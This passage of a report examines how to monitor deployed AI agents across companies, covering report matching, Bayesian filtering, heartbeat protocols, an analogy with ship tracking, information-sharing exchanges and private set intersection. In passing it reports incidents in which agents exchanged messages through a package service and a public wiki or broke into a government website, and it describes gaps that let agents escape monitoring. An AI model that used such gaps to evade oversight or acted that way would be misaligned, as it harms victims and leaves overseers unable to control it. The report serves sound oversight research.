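Sometimes an investigator doesn't need to know which instance was responsible. In the example with 75 wrong candidates, the chance of picking the right instance was below 1 per cent, but if one company ran all the candidates, the bank would still know whom to contact. A report should therefore give separate probabilities for the instance and the deployer, because a match can be almost certain for the deployer even when it is very uncertain for the instance.

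### Wrong merges and wrong splits

A wrong merge puts two agents in one track. Suppose a monitor merges reports about instance 17 with reports about a thief's copy of it. The track then shows one agent both booking seats and trying stolen bank passwords, and the travel agency gets the blame for what the copy did. If the agency shuts down instance 17, the monitor may treat the problem as solved while the copy keeps running.

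Wrong merges can also grow, because once a track contains both agents' accounts, new reports about either agent will seem to fit. A single mistaken link that joins a group of 20 reports to an unrelated group of 30 creates 600 false pairs.

A wrong split gives one agent two tracks. If instance 17 spends $600, switches to another model and spends $600 more, a monitor with a limit of $1,000 per agent may never raise an alarm. Incidents from before the switch may also be missing from the agent's new track.

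Requiring stronger evidence for each link reduces wrong merges but causes more wrong splits. Fellegi and Sunter suggest choosing thresholds according to how much harm each mistake would do. If shutting down the wrong instance would do nine times as much damage as failing to shut down the right one, a shutdown would make sense only if the probability of a match was above 90 per cent. The match at 25 per cent would fall far short of that, but it could easily justify asking the cloud company to preserve its logs.

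A monitor could make both kinds of mistake easier to correct by keeping the original reports and the reason for each link. If an analyst later learned that instance 17 had been copied at 14:05, they could separate the reports from after that time without losing the history the two agents share.

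## How are matched reports combined into a current picture?

Matching can show that five reports concern the same agent, but not whether that agent is still running. The next step, fusion, combines the matched reports into one estimate with a stated uncertainty. Some reports will be older than others, some will repeat one another, and agents may start, stop or multiply between reports. Engineers developed methods for these problems while tracking aircraft, ships and robots.

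### Detection, situations and threats

The usual model of fusion comes from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a research group in the American military. *DF-DM* (2024) dates the model to 1987 and lists the five levels of its 1999 revision, numbered 0 to 4. The table applies these levels to the travel agency's forty instances.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Data | Are the raw reports usable? | The airline's clock runs two minutes fast |
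| 1. Object | What is there, and in what state? | Instance 17 is running at the cloud company |
| 2. Situation | How do the objects relate to one another? | Forty instances are rebooking passengers from the same flight |
| 3. Impact | What could happen next? | They could take every seat on the last flight of the day |
| 4. Process | What should the monitor look at next? | Ask the airline for more frequent reports |

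*On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) calls this the de facto standard and adds a sixth level for the people who use the results.

A monitor can have strong evidence at one level but very weak evidence at the next. It might be 95 per cent sure that instance 17 is running and have no idea whether the instance will do harm. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in June, when they could see agents exchanging messages but misjudged what the agents might do next.

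A company that received a shared entry reading only "hostile agent" couldn't tell whether somebody had seen harm or only suspected it. Storing the detection and the threat judgement separately, each with its own probability, would avoid this problem.

### Predicting and updating one agent's state

At level 1, the usual method is Bayesian filtering. The monitor repeatedly predicts how the agent's state has changed since the last estimate, then corrects the prediction when a new report arrives.

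*State Estimation* (Li, 2026) shows why the prediction matters, using the example of an object that was in Shanghai an hour ago. If the object can jump instantly to any point in the universe, we can only guess at random where it is now, but if it is an aeroplane that has been heading west, it is probably near Wuhan. An agent can also jump between clouds, but most stay on the same one from one minute to the next, and a monitor can measure how often agents move or stop.

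Suppose instance 17 is running on cloud A, running on cloud B or stopped. In any ten minutes, a running instance has a 4 per cent chance of moving to the other cloud and a 6 per cent chance of stopping for good. Cloud B sends the monitor nothing, while cloud A sends it a status message about each of its instances every ten minutes. Of these messages, 5 per cent get lost.

| | Cloud A | Cloud B | Stopped |
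|---|---|---|---|
| Last estimate | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Prediction for ten minutes later | 72.4% | 12.2% | 15.4% |
| Cloud A's message doesn't arrive | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| The airline logs a request signed by instance 17 | 23% | 77% | 0.2% |

The prediction for cloud A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.04, or 72.4 per cent. The first term is the probability that the instance was on cloud A and stayed, and the second is the probability that it moved there from cloud B.

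To update the prediction, the monitor multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing the new evidence in that state, then rescales the results to total 100 per cent. The chance of silence from cloud A is 5 per cent if the instance is there and 100 per cent if it isn't. Suppose the chance of the airline's log entry is 50 per cent if the instance is running on either cloud and 0.1 per cent if it has stopped, since somebody else might be using its key.

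The monitor concludes with fair confidence that the instance is on cloud B, even though cloud B sent no reports. It could infer this only because it knew a message from cloud A was due, and none arrived. If cloud A reported at irregular times, a missing message would be much weaker evidence.

The state can also include the agent's permissions. Three permissions, such as searching, booking and paying, give eight combinations for each cloud. With 20 clouds and ten permissions there are 20,480 possible states, so a monitor would probably track permissions separately. The starting estimate would come from the deployer's records. A payment that went through would be strong evidence that the agent could pay, even if the records didn't list that permission.

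### Counting agents that start, stop and multiply

The example follows one instance that the monitor already knows about. In practice, new agents appear, old ones stop and some agents launch others, so the monitor doesn't know how many there are. Mathematicians describe this situation with a random finite set. *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Probabilistic Framework for Search and Track Missions* (2023) defines it as a set in which the number of members is random and their order doesn't matter.

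In tracking, "birth" means that an object appears, "death" that it disappears, and "spawning" that it produces other objects. Spawning is especially hard to calculate. *Multi-Object Tracking with Multiple Birth, Death, and Spawn Scenarios* (2016), which tests its method on objects in space, warns that the number of possible explanations can reach billions even for a moderate number of objects.

Ronald Mahler's probability hypothesis density (PHD) filter avoids most of this work by estimating how many targets are in each region without identifying them. *Resilience in multi-robot multi-target tracking with unknown number of targets through reconfiguration* (2020) explains that the full calculation is generally intractable, so the filter keeps only the first statistical moment, here the expected number of targets at each point.

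For agents, a region could be one website. A simplified version of the prediction is:

predicted number = new arrivals + (share that stay + copies started per agent) × current number

Suppose the airline's site has about 100 agents. Over the next ten minutes, 80 per cent stay, each of the 100 starts an average of 0.3 copies that also use the site, and 12 unrelated agents arrive. The predicted number of agents is 12 + (0.8 + 0.3) × 100, or 122.

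The site's bot detector then produces m reports. If N is the predicted number, d the chance of detecting each agent and f the expected number of false alarms, the update is:

new estimate = (1 − d) × N + m × dN / (dN + f)

The first part of the estimate covers agents that are present but undetected. The second counts each report as a fraction of an agent, because some reports are false alarms. With d at 0.5 and f at 9, the expected number of reports is 70, made up of 61 real detections and 9 false alarms. If the monitor receives 84 reports, the estimate rises to 61 + 84 × 61/70, or about 134.

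This would be enough for an airline deciding how much server capacity it needs, or for a regulator checking whether the number of agents making payments has doubled. It wouldn't show whether instance 17 is one of the 134, so a monitor would still need individual tracks for agents under investigation.

If the detector always misses some kinds of agent, d is zero for them, and the formula returns the prediction unchanged. The estimate then depends entirely on the monitor's assumptions. Capture-recapture has the same limitation. Li distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty. A car's speed is uncertain if its speedometer is inaccurate, but unobservable if the car has no motion sensor. An instance that runs on private hardware and uses only private tools is unobservable in this sense, and more reports from other companies wouldn't help.

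### Three reports, or one report three times

Suppose a monitor starts with a 10 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that a thief has copied instance 17. Three companies each report evidence that multiplies the odds of a copy by 4. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 / 9, or about 7.1 to 1, which is a probability of 88 per cent.

If the cloud company and the airline were both passing on a warning from the model company, the three reports count as one piece of evidence. The odds are 4/9 and the probability is 31 per cent. If two of the three reports are independent and the third is a repeat, the probability is 64 per cent.

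The starting probability, or prior, can also be counted more than once. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, explain that multiplying the odds in finished reports repeats any prior the reports share. If each company had already calculated a probability of 31 per cent, multiplying their odds would give odds of (4/9)³, a probability of only 8 per cent, even though all three reports contain evidence for a copy. Dividing by the prior odds twice, once for each extra report, brings the answer back to 88 per cent.

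The best protection against errors in combining reports is to record where each one came from. Tammet and colleagues tested this with three lines of reasoning for one conclusion. The second line shared one premise with the first and a different one with the third. Counting each premise once gave the correct probability that at least one line held, 89.8 per cent. Combining the lines in successive pairs gave 83.2 per cent, because the first merger discarded details that the next one needed.

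Companies should therefore attach the reference number of the original observation to each report instead of passing on only a probability. Software could then recognise the model company's warning when it arrived for the third time. Repeated evidence is harder to recognise when a company rewrites a warning in its own words, or when two companies buy the same bot detector and its mistakes appear in both their logs.

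### Combining reports whose connection is unknown

Often nobody knows how much two reports overlap. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* warns that wrongly treating estimates as independent produces overconfident results. A common remedy for numerical estimates is covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997.

Suppose reports A and B contain estimates xA and xB. Each comes with a covariance, PA or PB, which describes how large the errors are and how they vary together. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the formulas for the combined covariance P and estimate x:

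P⁻¹ = ω PA⁻¹ + (1 − ω) PB⁻¹

x = P (ω PA⁻¹ xA + (1 − ω) PB⁻¹ xB)

An inverse covariance, such as PA⁻¹, measures precision. If the reports were independent, the monitor could add their full precisions. Covariance intersection instead adds a share ω of one precision to a share 1 − ω of the other, so it can't count the same information twice. The monitor chooses ω between 0 and 1 to make the result as precise as possible. As long as neither company understates its own errors, the calculated precision won't be too high, however the reports are related.

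Suppose the cloud company can estimate when the agency's instances started to within 1 minute and their number to within 3. The model company is accurate to within 3 minutes and 1 instance. If the reports are independent, the combined errors are about 0.9 minutes and 0.9 instances. Covariance intersection, with ω at one half, gives about 1.3 minutes and 1.3 instances. Both methods produce the same estimates and differ only in the stated precision.

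When there is only one quantity to estimate, covariance intersection can't improve on the better report, because choosing ω for the greatest precision means using the more accurate report and ignoring the other. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) presents covariance intersection as the optimal cautious method for the problem it studies. The method can still greatly overstate the possible error, as it did in an example from *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016).

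For yes-or-no questions, the counterpart is to average the reports on a logarithmic scale. *Formal Definitions of Conservative Probability Distribution Functions (PDFs)* (2019) gives the general version, called the log-linear opinion pool. For two reports with odds o1 and o2, it becomes:

combined odds = o1^w × o2^(1 − w)

Here w is the weight of the first report. With three or more reports, the weights must still total 1. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) explains that averaging rules are immune to double counting. Averaging three reports of 31 per cent gives 31 per cent, which is correct if they repeat one source. If they are independent, the correct answer is 88 per cent, and a monitor that averaged them and raised an alarm at 50 per cent would miss the copy.

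Averaging also gives influence to companies that have no evidence. If one company reports 31 per cent and another only repeats the 10 per cent prior, equal weights give 18 per cent. A company with no evidence should not send a probability.

Tammet and colleagues used a simulated betting game to measure how much money a player loses by combining two sources with the wrong rule. The player divided their money between two outcomes according to the sources' combined probability. When the sources had independent evidence, averaging on the logarithmic scale made the player's money grow 0.070 bits per round more slowly than multiplying did. At that rate, a player who averaged would have about 1/128 as much money after 100 rounds as one who multiplied. When both sources exaggerated their evidence in a particular way, averaging was the correct rule, and multiplying slowed growth by 0.118 bits per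 round.

Erring on the side of caution therefore did less harm in this comparison, though the game used invented sources, and the effects could be quite different for agents. A monitor could reasonably average reports that might share a source, then multiply the results from groups it knows to be independent. Keeping those groups separate matters more than the choice of weights.

### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

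Even a correct report loses value as it ages. Suppose half of all runs stop within any two-hour period and none restart. If a monitor was 95 per cent sure that an agent was running when someone saw it, the probability that it is still running is:

95% × (1/2)^(age of the report / half-life)

After six hours, or three half-lives, the probability is about 12 per cent. The table shows how much this depends on the half-life.

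| Half-life of runs | After 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 24% | 0.02% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 hours | 90% | 67% | 12% | Almost 0 |
| 1 week | 95% | 95% | 93% | 64% |

A single half-life for all agents would be misleading. If some runs last minutes and others last weeks, an agent that has already run for a day is probably one of the long-running ones. The monitor would need separate half-lives for different kinds of agent, and the obvious way to measure them would be from providers' logs of when instances start and stop.

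The parts of an entry also go out of date at different speeds. Six hours later, an instance has probably stopped or moved, but the travel agency is still responsible for what it did, and a stolen password works until somebody changes it. A shared picture should therefore show an age for each field instead of one for the whole entry.

Incident reports often arrive far too late to show which agents are running. SAFE's draft, for example, allows four business days for the first report. But late reports can show recurring patterns. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a software package service in one case and through a public wiki in another. Someone who had read both accounts could look for the same behaviour elsewhere, even though the original agents had stopped. The monitor can also use late reports to correct its assumptions about how often agents move or start copies, which improves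 later predictions.

### Automatic status messages

A current picture needs automatic messages. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a format for agents to report their condition to a server their operator runs. The protocol is a working draft from October 2026 that no standards body has endorsed.

Each agent sends regular messages, called heartbeats, at an interval it declares in advance, between one second and five minutes. If the server receives no heartbeat for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable. An agent that sends a heartbeat every ten seconds would be marked after 25 seconds without one, which allows for one lost message and a short delay. The server still displays the agent's last known task but labels it stale. The server may treat the agent as offline after a further period, which Gosmar and colleagues recommend setting to 24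 hours.

When an agent misses a heartbeat, "unreachable" is a better label than "stopped", because the connection may have broken or the agent may have moved to another cloud. A monitor could use the missed heartbeat as evidence in a Bayesian filter, as with cloud A's missing message.

A heartbeat can also continue after the agent has stopped doing useful work. The draft therefore has an optional counter that goes up whenever the agent completes a step, such as a model or tool call. If the counter stays the same for too long while the agent is supposed to be working, the server marks the agent as stalled. Waiting for a person's approval doesn't count as stalling.

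Hong (2026), in *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications*, describes a similar arrangement in a system for managing a company's agents. Its heartbeats come from the runner, the software that runs an agent on a registered computer. A central screen groups the runners by computer and shows when each last reported. Hong notes that a heartbeat shows only that the runner reported recently. To check what the agent did, an operator needs other records, such as a receipt from the service it used.

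| Message | Sent by | Evidence that | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat in ASP | The agent, or a program reporting for it | It was running a moment ago | Whether its reports are true |
| Progress counter in ASP | The agent | It completed another step | Whether it had permission for that step |
| Runner heartbeat in AZOWL | The software that runs the agent | The runner is still reporting | What the agent did |
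| Service receipt in AZOWL | The service the agent used | An action took effect | Whether the agent is still running |

Neither design would produce a shared picture by itself. Each ASP server covers one deployment, and Gosmar and colleagues leave combining several servers for future work. Their format also identifies agents rather than instances. When many short-lived instances do one agent's work, Gosmar and colleagues recommend that a longer-lasting program report for them under the agent's single identifier. The travel agency's forty instances could then appear as one line. Hong's system covers agents that a company has registered, and he tested it in 28 runs with synthetic data and a few checks of deployed parts.

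### What ships' broadcasts miss

The deeper problem is that only cooperating agents send status messages. Ship tracking is a useful precedent because researchers have measured how much a picture based on self-reports can miss.

Many ships broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). *Attention-Aware Graph Neural Network Modeling for AIS Reception Area Prediction* explains that large commercial and passenger ships must carry it, while smaller vessels may choose a cheaper version. Crews can falsify the signals, and others can jam them.

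In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) compared these broadcasts with satellite radar, which detects ships whether or not they broadcast. They analysed images from 2017 to 2021 covering more than 15 per cent of the ocean, where over three quarters of industrial activity takes place. Software found the vessels in the images and estimated which were fishing. The researchers matched the detections to 53 billion AIS positions and classed unmatched vessels as not publicly tracked.

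Between 72 and 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels had no match, compared with 21 to 30 per cent of other vessel activity, mostly transport and energy. Because of these gaps, Europe and Asia appeared to have similar amounts of fishing in the AIS data alone, but Asia accounted for 70 per cent of the fishing vessels that the radar detected.

An unmatched ship may be hiding, but it may also be exempt from AIS or broadcasting where satellites receive the signal badly, as Paolo and colleagues think many of Asia's transport ships were. The radar also missed some vessels, detecting more than 90 per cent of those at least 50 metres long but only a little over 70 per cent of those 25 metres long. The satellites passed over most coastal waters about once every six days, so the resulting map shows typical activity rather than the ships at sea now.

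A smaller study suggests that one correction factor wouldn't work everywhere. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, estimated that vessels that weren't broadcasting accounted for about 35 per cent of longline fishing north of Madagascar, but only 10 per cent near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. Similarly, a survey of agents at banks might reveal little about agents on public wikis.

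### What could serve as radar for agents

For agents, an independent sensor would be any record that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Gosmar and colleagues include a version of this within one deployment, where a supervising program, a safety filter or another agent can report on an agent. The server shows some of these observations next to the agent's own account. An agent under an attacker's control could send perfect heartbeats indefinitely, but it couldn't remove a quarantine that an operator had imposed.

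Across companies, the candidate sources are the logs that providers already keep and sightings from decoys. Each is limited to one organisation's customers or visitors, so none covers a whole area as satellite radar does.

A single website could still repeat the ship study on a small scale by checking how many of the agents it detects present a valid identifier. Suppose it has 100,000 sessions, of which 2,000 come from agents. Of those agents, 1,200 sign their requests and 800 don't. The website runs a behavioural detector on every unsigned session. The detector catches 760 of the 800 unsigned agents but also flags 980 of the 98,000 people, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

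The website would count 1,740 unsigned agents and conclude that 59 per cent of its agents don't identify themselves, when the true figure is 40 per cent. It could correct for the false alarms if it knew their rate, but a small error in that rate would make the estimate much less accurate. If the real rate were 1.5 per cent and the website assumed 1 per cent, its corrected estimate would be 52 per cent. The problem is easier for radar, because most of the sea is empty, while most of a website's visitors may be people.

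## Who could run the picture, and what stands in the way?

A website can count the unidentified agents among its own visitors, but a wider picture would need records from many companies. An industry exchange, a group of AI developers or a government could combine them. Alternatively, companies could keep their records to themselves and answer one another's questions about them.

### An industry exchange

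Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), an industry-run body to detect AI agents that attack computers. AI model companies, including small ones, and cloud companies from many countries would report signs of suspicious activity to it. Its analysts would look for campaigns that no member could recognise alone. National cyber response teams and existing sharing groups, such as those for banks, would not be members but would supply clues and pass on alerts.

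An attacker can spread one operation over several companies' models, so members might have to share raw activity data almost immediately. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to CRISP, an American programme in which electricity companies install devices that automatically send network data to a central team. CRISP covers about 70 per cent of the North American electricity market. ACE could put similar sensors at the gateways through which customers reach a model. But model companies would probably need a stronger reason to join than electricity companies, which share data to protect their own networks, because they would be sharing their customers' activity mainly to protect other people.

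ACE is only a proposal, but the Global Signal Exchange, on which it is modelled, already operates against online fraud. According to PPC Land, the exchange is a British non-profit owned by Oxford Information Labs and co-founded by Google. Members contribute signals, such as fraudulent web addresses, and can search other members' signals. Vetted partners choose who receives their data, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange*.

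The exchange grew from about 40 million signals in its October 2024 pilot to 1.2 billion in June 2026. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of shared signals were new to the organisations that received them. These numbers don't measure how much fraud the exchange prevented, but one case gives a better idea. According to Mobile Europe's *UK’s Global Signal Exchange wins UN and hyperscalers’ backing*, Britain's National Crime Agency shared 87 email addresses and four web addresses, and Google's analysis of them led to the disruption of nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts and the discovery of more than 5,000 fake websites.

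The exchange published this case study itself and may have chosen its best result, but it shows that a few clues can be enough when the recipient has detailed records of its own. Agents would be harder to trace this way because an agent, unlike a fraudulent web address, may present a different label to each company.

### Sharing among AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that its member companies signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share three kinds of information:

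- flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The companies may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving detection or preparing for incidents. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and reports concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures. It wants to add other developers and explore sharing information with governments.

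The agreement includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which are missing from the alliance behind SAFE. But it covers warnings about threats rather than a list of running agents, and it doesn't include victims such as Hugging Face. Mittelsteadt and colleagues criticise the Forum for leaving out cloud companies that don't develop advanced models. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are already members and run large clouds, so some of the missing records belong to them.

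### Monitoring by governments

The United Arab Emirates has what it calls a control tower for its federal government's AI agents. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that every federal agent must connect to it, and that it logs the agents' actions and reasoning. AI systems and people audit the logs to check that agents stay within their authority. In *The currency of the future is trust* (2026), the state news agency WAM quotes the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, as saying in October that the control tower already exists.

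If it works as he describes, this is the closest thing in operation to a shared picture. But it covers a single deployer, a government that can order its own offices to connect. No results seem to be public yet. The control tower also wouldn't show a foreign agent breaking into a ministry's website, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, because that agent would never have connected to it. McMullen argues in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that governments need their own records for such cases, so they don't have to rely on the account of the company whose agent was involved.

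In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) call for the EU to adopt a real-time monitoring strategy. They argue that EU rules suit human operators and software that stays the same, not agents that act at machine speed. An EU monitor would need records from American companies, and political decisions could interrupt access to those records. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how an American export-control directive led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers in 2026.

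### Leaving records where they are

In a federated design, each company keeps its own records and shares only questions and answers with the others. A bank might ask whether anyone saw a certain credential between 14:02 and 14:09. The model company and the cloud company would search their own logs and reply, then decide whether to release more. A small central office could approve members and record who asked what.

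Mittelsteadt and colleagues include a federated network among their options for ACE, but nobody appears to run one for agents. The design would work better for investigations than for a continuous picture, because companies would answer only when asked. They might also have deleted the relevant logs or be slow to reply. If each of ten companies has a 95 per cent chance of answering within a minute, independently of the others, the chance that all ten will is only about 60 per cent.

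The table compares the arrangements. The federated row describes one possible version.

| Arrangement | Who contributes | Who can search | What they share | Who can act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Model and cloud companies | The exchange's analysts | Signs of attacks, possibly raw activity data | Members, with the exchange coordinating | Proposal |
| Global Signal Exchange | Vetted companies and public agencies | Members, within limits that contributors set | Signals of fraud | Each member on its own service; the police | Operating |
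| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers | No central search; members receive what others share | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Each developer | Operating |
| UAE control tower | Federal agencies' agents | Government auditors and AI systems | Actions and reasoning | Presumably the government | Operating, according to the minister |
| Federated design | Any company with relevant records | Approved members, for a stated reason | Questions and answers | The company that holds the account or server | Illustration |

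### How private set intersection works

A company can reveal information by asking another company about agents. For example, if the airline sends the model company a list of agents to check, the model company learns which agents visited the airline. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest exploring secure multi-party computation, a group of methods that let organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. One of these methods, private set intersection, lets two companies find the identifiers that appear on both their lists without revealing the others.

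Suppose the model company has instances 17 and 18 on its list, and the airline has 17 and 52. One common version of the method works like this:

1. Both companies use the same public formula to turn each identifier into a number. Suppose instance 17 becomes 2, instance 18 becomes 3 and instance 52 becomes 4.
2. Each company chooses a secret number and "blinds" its list with it. It raises each entry to the power of the secret number, divides by 47 and keeps the remainder. The model company's secret is 3, so it sends 8 and 27. The airline's secret is 5, so it sends 32 and 37.
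3. Each company blinds the other's list with its own secret and returns the results in the same order. The airline turns 8 and 27 into 9 and 42, while the model company turns 32 and 37 into 9 and 34.
4. Each company compares the two lists of results. The number 9 is on both, and each company knows which of its own entries produced it. Both now know that they share instance 17.

| Instance | On whose list | Starting number | Blinded once | Blinded twice |
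|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Both | 2 | 8 by the model company, 32 by the airline | 9 |
| 18 | Model company | 3 | 27 | 42 |
| 52 | Airline | 4 | 37 | 34 |

The method works because the order of blinding makes no difference. If h is the starting number and a and b are the secrets, then (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find the secrets.

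The companies still learn how long each other's lists are, unless they add random entries to hide the length. A dishonest company could also add guessed identifiers to its list. If identifiers ran from 1 to 1,000, it could enter all of them and learn which agents the other company had seen. Long random identifiers would prevent this.

In another version, the companies shuffle the lists before returning them, so they learn only how many identifiers they have in common. That number is the overlap m in the capture-recapture formula, so two companies could estimate the size of an agent population without identifying any agent to each other.

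### When identifiers are missing or inexact

Private set intersection can't match an agent that has no identifier, or one that shows a different identifier to each company. A small difference in format also prevents a match, because "instance 17" and "instance-17" produce unrelated numbers. If an agent uses a copied key, the method will produce a false match.

Companies could try matching other details, such as the target and the time, but these would have to agree exactly. Suppose two companies log the same request four seconds apart. Rounding both times down to the minute would usually produce a match, but about 7 per cent of the time the entries would fall in different minutes. If one company's clock is two minutes fast, the entries will never match. Also comparing entries from neighbouring minutes would catch more true matches but also more false ones, particularly on a busy website.

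The scoring methods from record linkage can handle such differences. Companies could in principle run them under secure multi-party computation, but they would have to agree on the probabilities beforehand and do much more calculation. Even an exact match shows only that both companies recorded the same identifier, so someone would still have to ask for the logs to find out what the agent did.

### Following agents means following people

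An agent that compares clinics or looks for a divorce lawyer leaves a record of its user's private life. The data ACE would analyse might include chat logs and models' written reasoning. Removing names wouldn't fully protect users. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research showing that the combination of agents a person uses can correlate strongly with features of that person's identity.

A large fleet can also have relatively few people behind it. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days, but only about 17,000 people controlled them. A record of all those agents would also have been a detailed record of those people.

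One reply is to share less data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want research into how little data would still allow detection. An exchange could hold only times and coded account numbers, delete them after a few weeks, and leave conversations with the companies that already have them. It could also allow searches of the records only after a specific incident.

These limits make sense for investigating a break-in. A continuous picture is harder to justify because companies would have to collect data before they suspected anyone, and most of it would be about harmless activity. A count of active agents could avoid most of this intrusion, but it wouldn't help a bank find the agent that had attacked it.

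### Who could shut an agent down

If one organisation could tell every member to block an agent, a mistake could cut the travel agency off from its model, its server and the airline's booking system at once. ACE would eventually help coordinate such action, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues leave the legal requirements to later research.

A state could use the same power against critics. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* warns that government AI faces little oversight in a country with no democratic checks and limited press freedom. The control tower monitors the government's own agents, but some of those agents help with tax audits and public services, so their logs probably contain information about residents.

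An industry exchange would concentrate power too. Google co-founded the Global Signal Exchange, contributes to it and supplies the cloud service it uses. The exchange ranks web hosts and other companies by how much they contribute to fraud. A similar ranking of AI companies could help customers avoid careless ones, but whoever influenced the formula could use it to damage a rival.

Separating searches from enforcement would reduce the risk. The exchange could send a warning and let each company decide how to respond, while an outside body checked the search records and heard appeals. This would be slower, and an agent might do a lot of damage in the meantime. Companies could respond first with a short, limited measure, such as pausing payments for an hour, and require a person to approve anything longer.

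### Secrets, lawsuits and competition law

A running count of agents would show competitors which companies were gaining customers. Federated searches and private set intersection could keep most of this information secret, but companies would still have to trust the other members not to misuse matches.

Companies risk liability both when they report and when they act on shared reports. PPC Land asks who would be responsible if a shared signal contributed to a wrongful takedown, and SAFE's draft has no safe harbour for reports. Governments could protect honest reporting while leaving companies liable for careless action. This would encourage early warnings without encouraging companies to block agents on weak evidence.

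The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers will share less if taking part in a forum exposes them to reporting requirements. That is a good reason to protect discussion of near misses. But if the protection is too broad, developers could discuss a serious incident among themselves while its victims heard nothing. It would be better to keep the duty to report serious incidents even when a developer has already shared them through a forum.

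Competition law limits what rivals can tell each other, because shared information can help them coordinate prices or exclude a competitor. The Forum built its legal arrangements with competition law in mind and restricts its agreement to defined risks and uses. The law therefore seems to allow some sharing, but a live list of customers' agents would be much harder to defend than a warning about a security flaw.

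Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider clear legal permission essential. They point to uncertainty about the future of the main American law on sharing cyber threat information and about how EU privacy law will be interpreted, and to rules that require companies to keep data within a country. Anti-fraud groups already face this problem. PPC Land describes a survey of 37 platforms that analyse data together to fight fraud. In the survey, 91 per cent of anti-fraud leaders considered cross-border sharing essential, but most of the platforms operated within one country.

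### False reports and stolen records

A rival could falsely report that the travel agency's agents had tried stolen passwords. If members automatically blocked any reported agent, the agency might lose a day's bookings before anyone checked the report. A more skilful attacker could try the passwords using a copy of the agency's key, so that even honest reports would name the wrong company.

The Global Signal Exchange partly addresses bad reports. Since June 2026, members have been able to report automatically whether signals proved correct, and contributors can see how their own signals performed. This should help identify careless members. It would be less effective against a company that sent 999 accurate reports to build a good record, then one false report to hurt a competitor.

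The operator of a shared picture could require members to sign their reports, which would make lying easier to punish. Before recommending a block, the operator could ask for evidence from a second company with separate records and give the accused company a chance to respond. Private set intersection can't detect false reports, because it compares the entries on two lists without checking whether they are true.

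The records would also attract thieves. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, a misconfigured database at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access tokens, tens of thousands of email addresses and private messages between agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that a break-in at ACE could show attackers how its members detect them. An exchange could limit the damage by never storing working credentials and deleting old data.

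A federated design has no single database to steal, but an attacker could get in through any member's login. Someone with a stolen login could ask whether anyone had noticed a particular agent, then move the agent if someone had. Members would need limits on searches and a way to spot unusual ones.

### Agents that stay outside

Some agents would never appear in the records, however well the organisation was run. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacks from independently operated open models to remain difficult to observe under any scheme. When those models run on private hardware, not even a cloud company can see them. A government that uses agents for spying has no reason to register them.

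Rival governments could still warn each other about accidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would share.

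In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff. He thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to the other country's websites. Another specialist, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare break-in probably wouldn't meet that narrower threshold.

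The channel still seems to be in preparation. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the United States and China were establishing it. He described a way to warn the other side promptly about serious incidents, which is much less than a shared record of agents. Even a working channel would mainly help with accidents, since neither government is likely to report its own spying.

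### What an incomplete picture is good for

A picture that left out these agents would still cover accidents in which the developers have logs to search, as they did in most of the best-documented accidents of 2026. It would be useful for such accidents even if no attackers took part.

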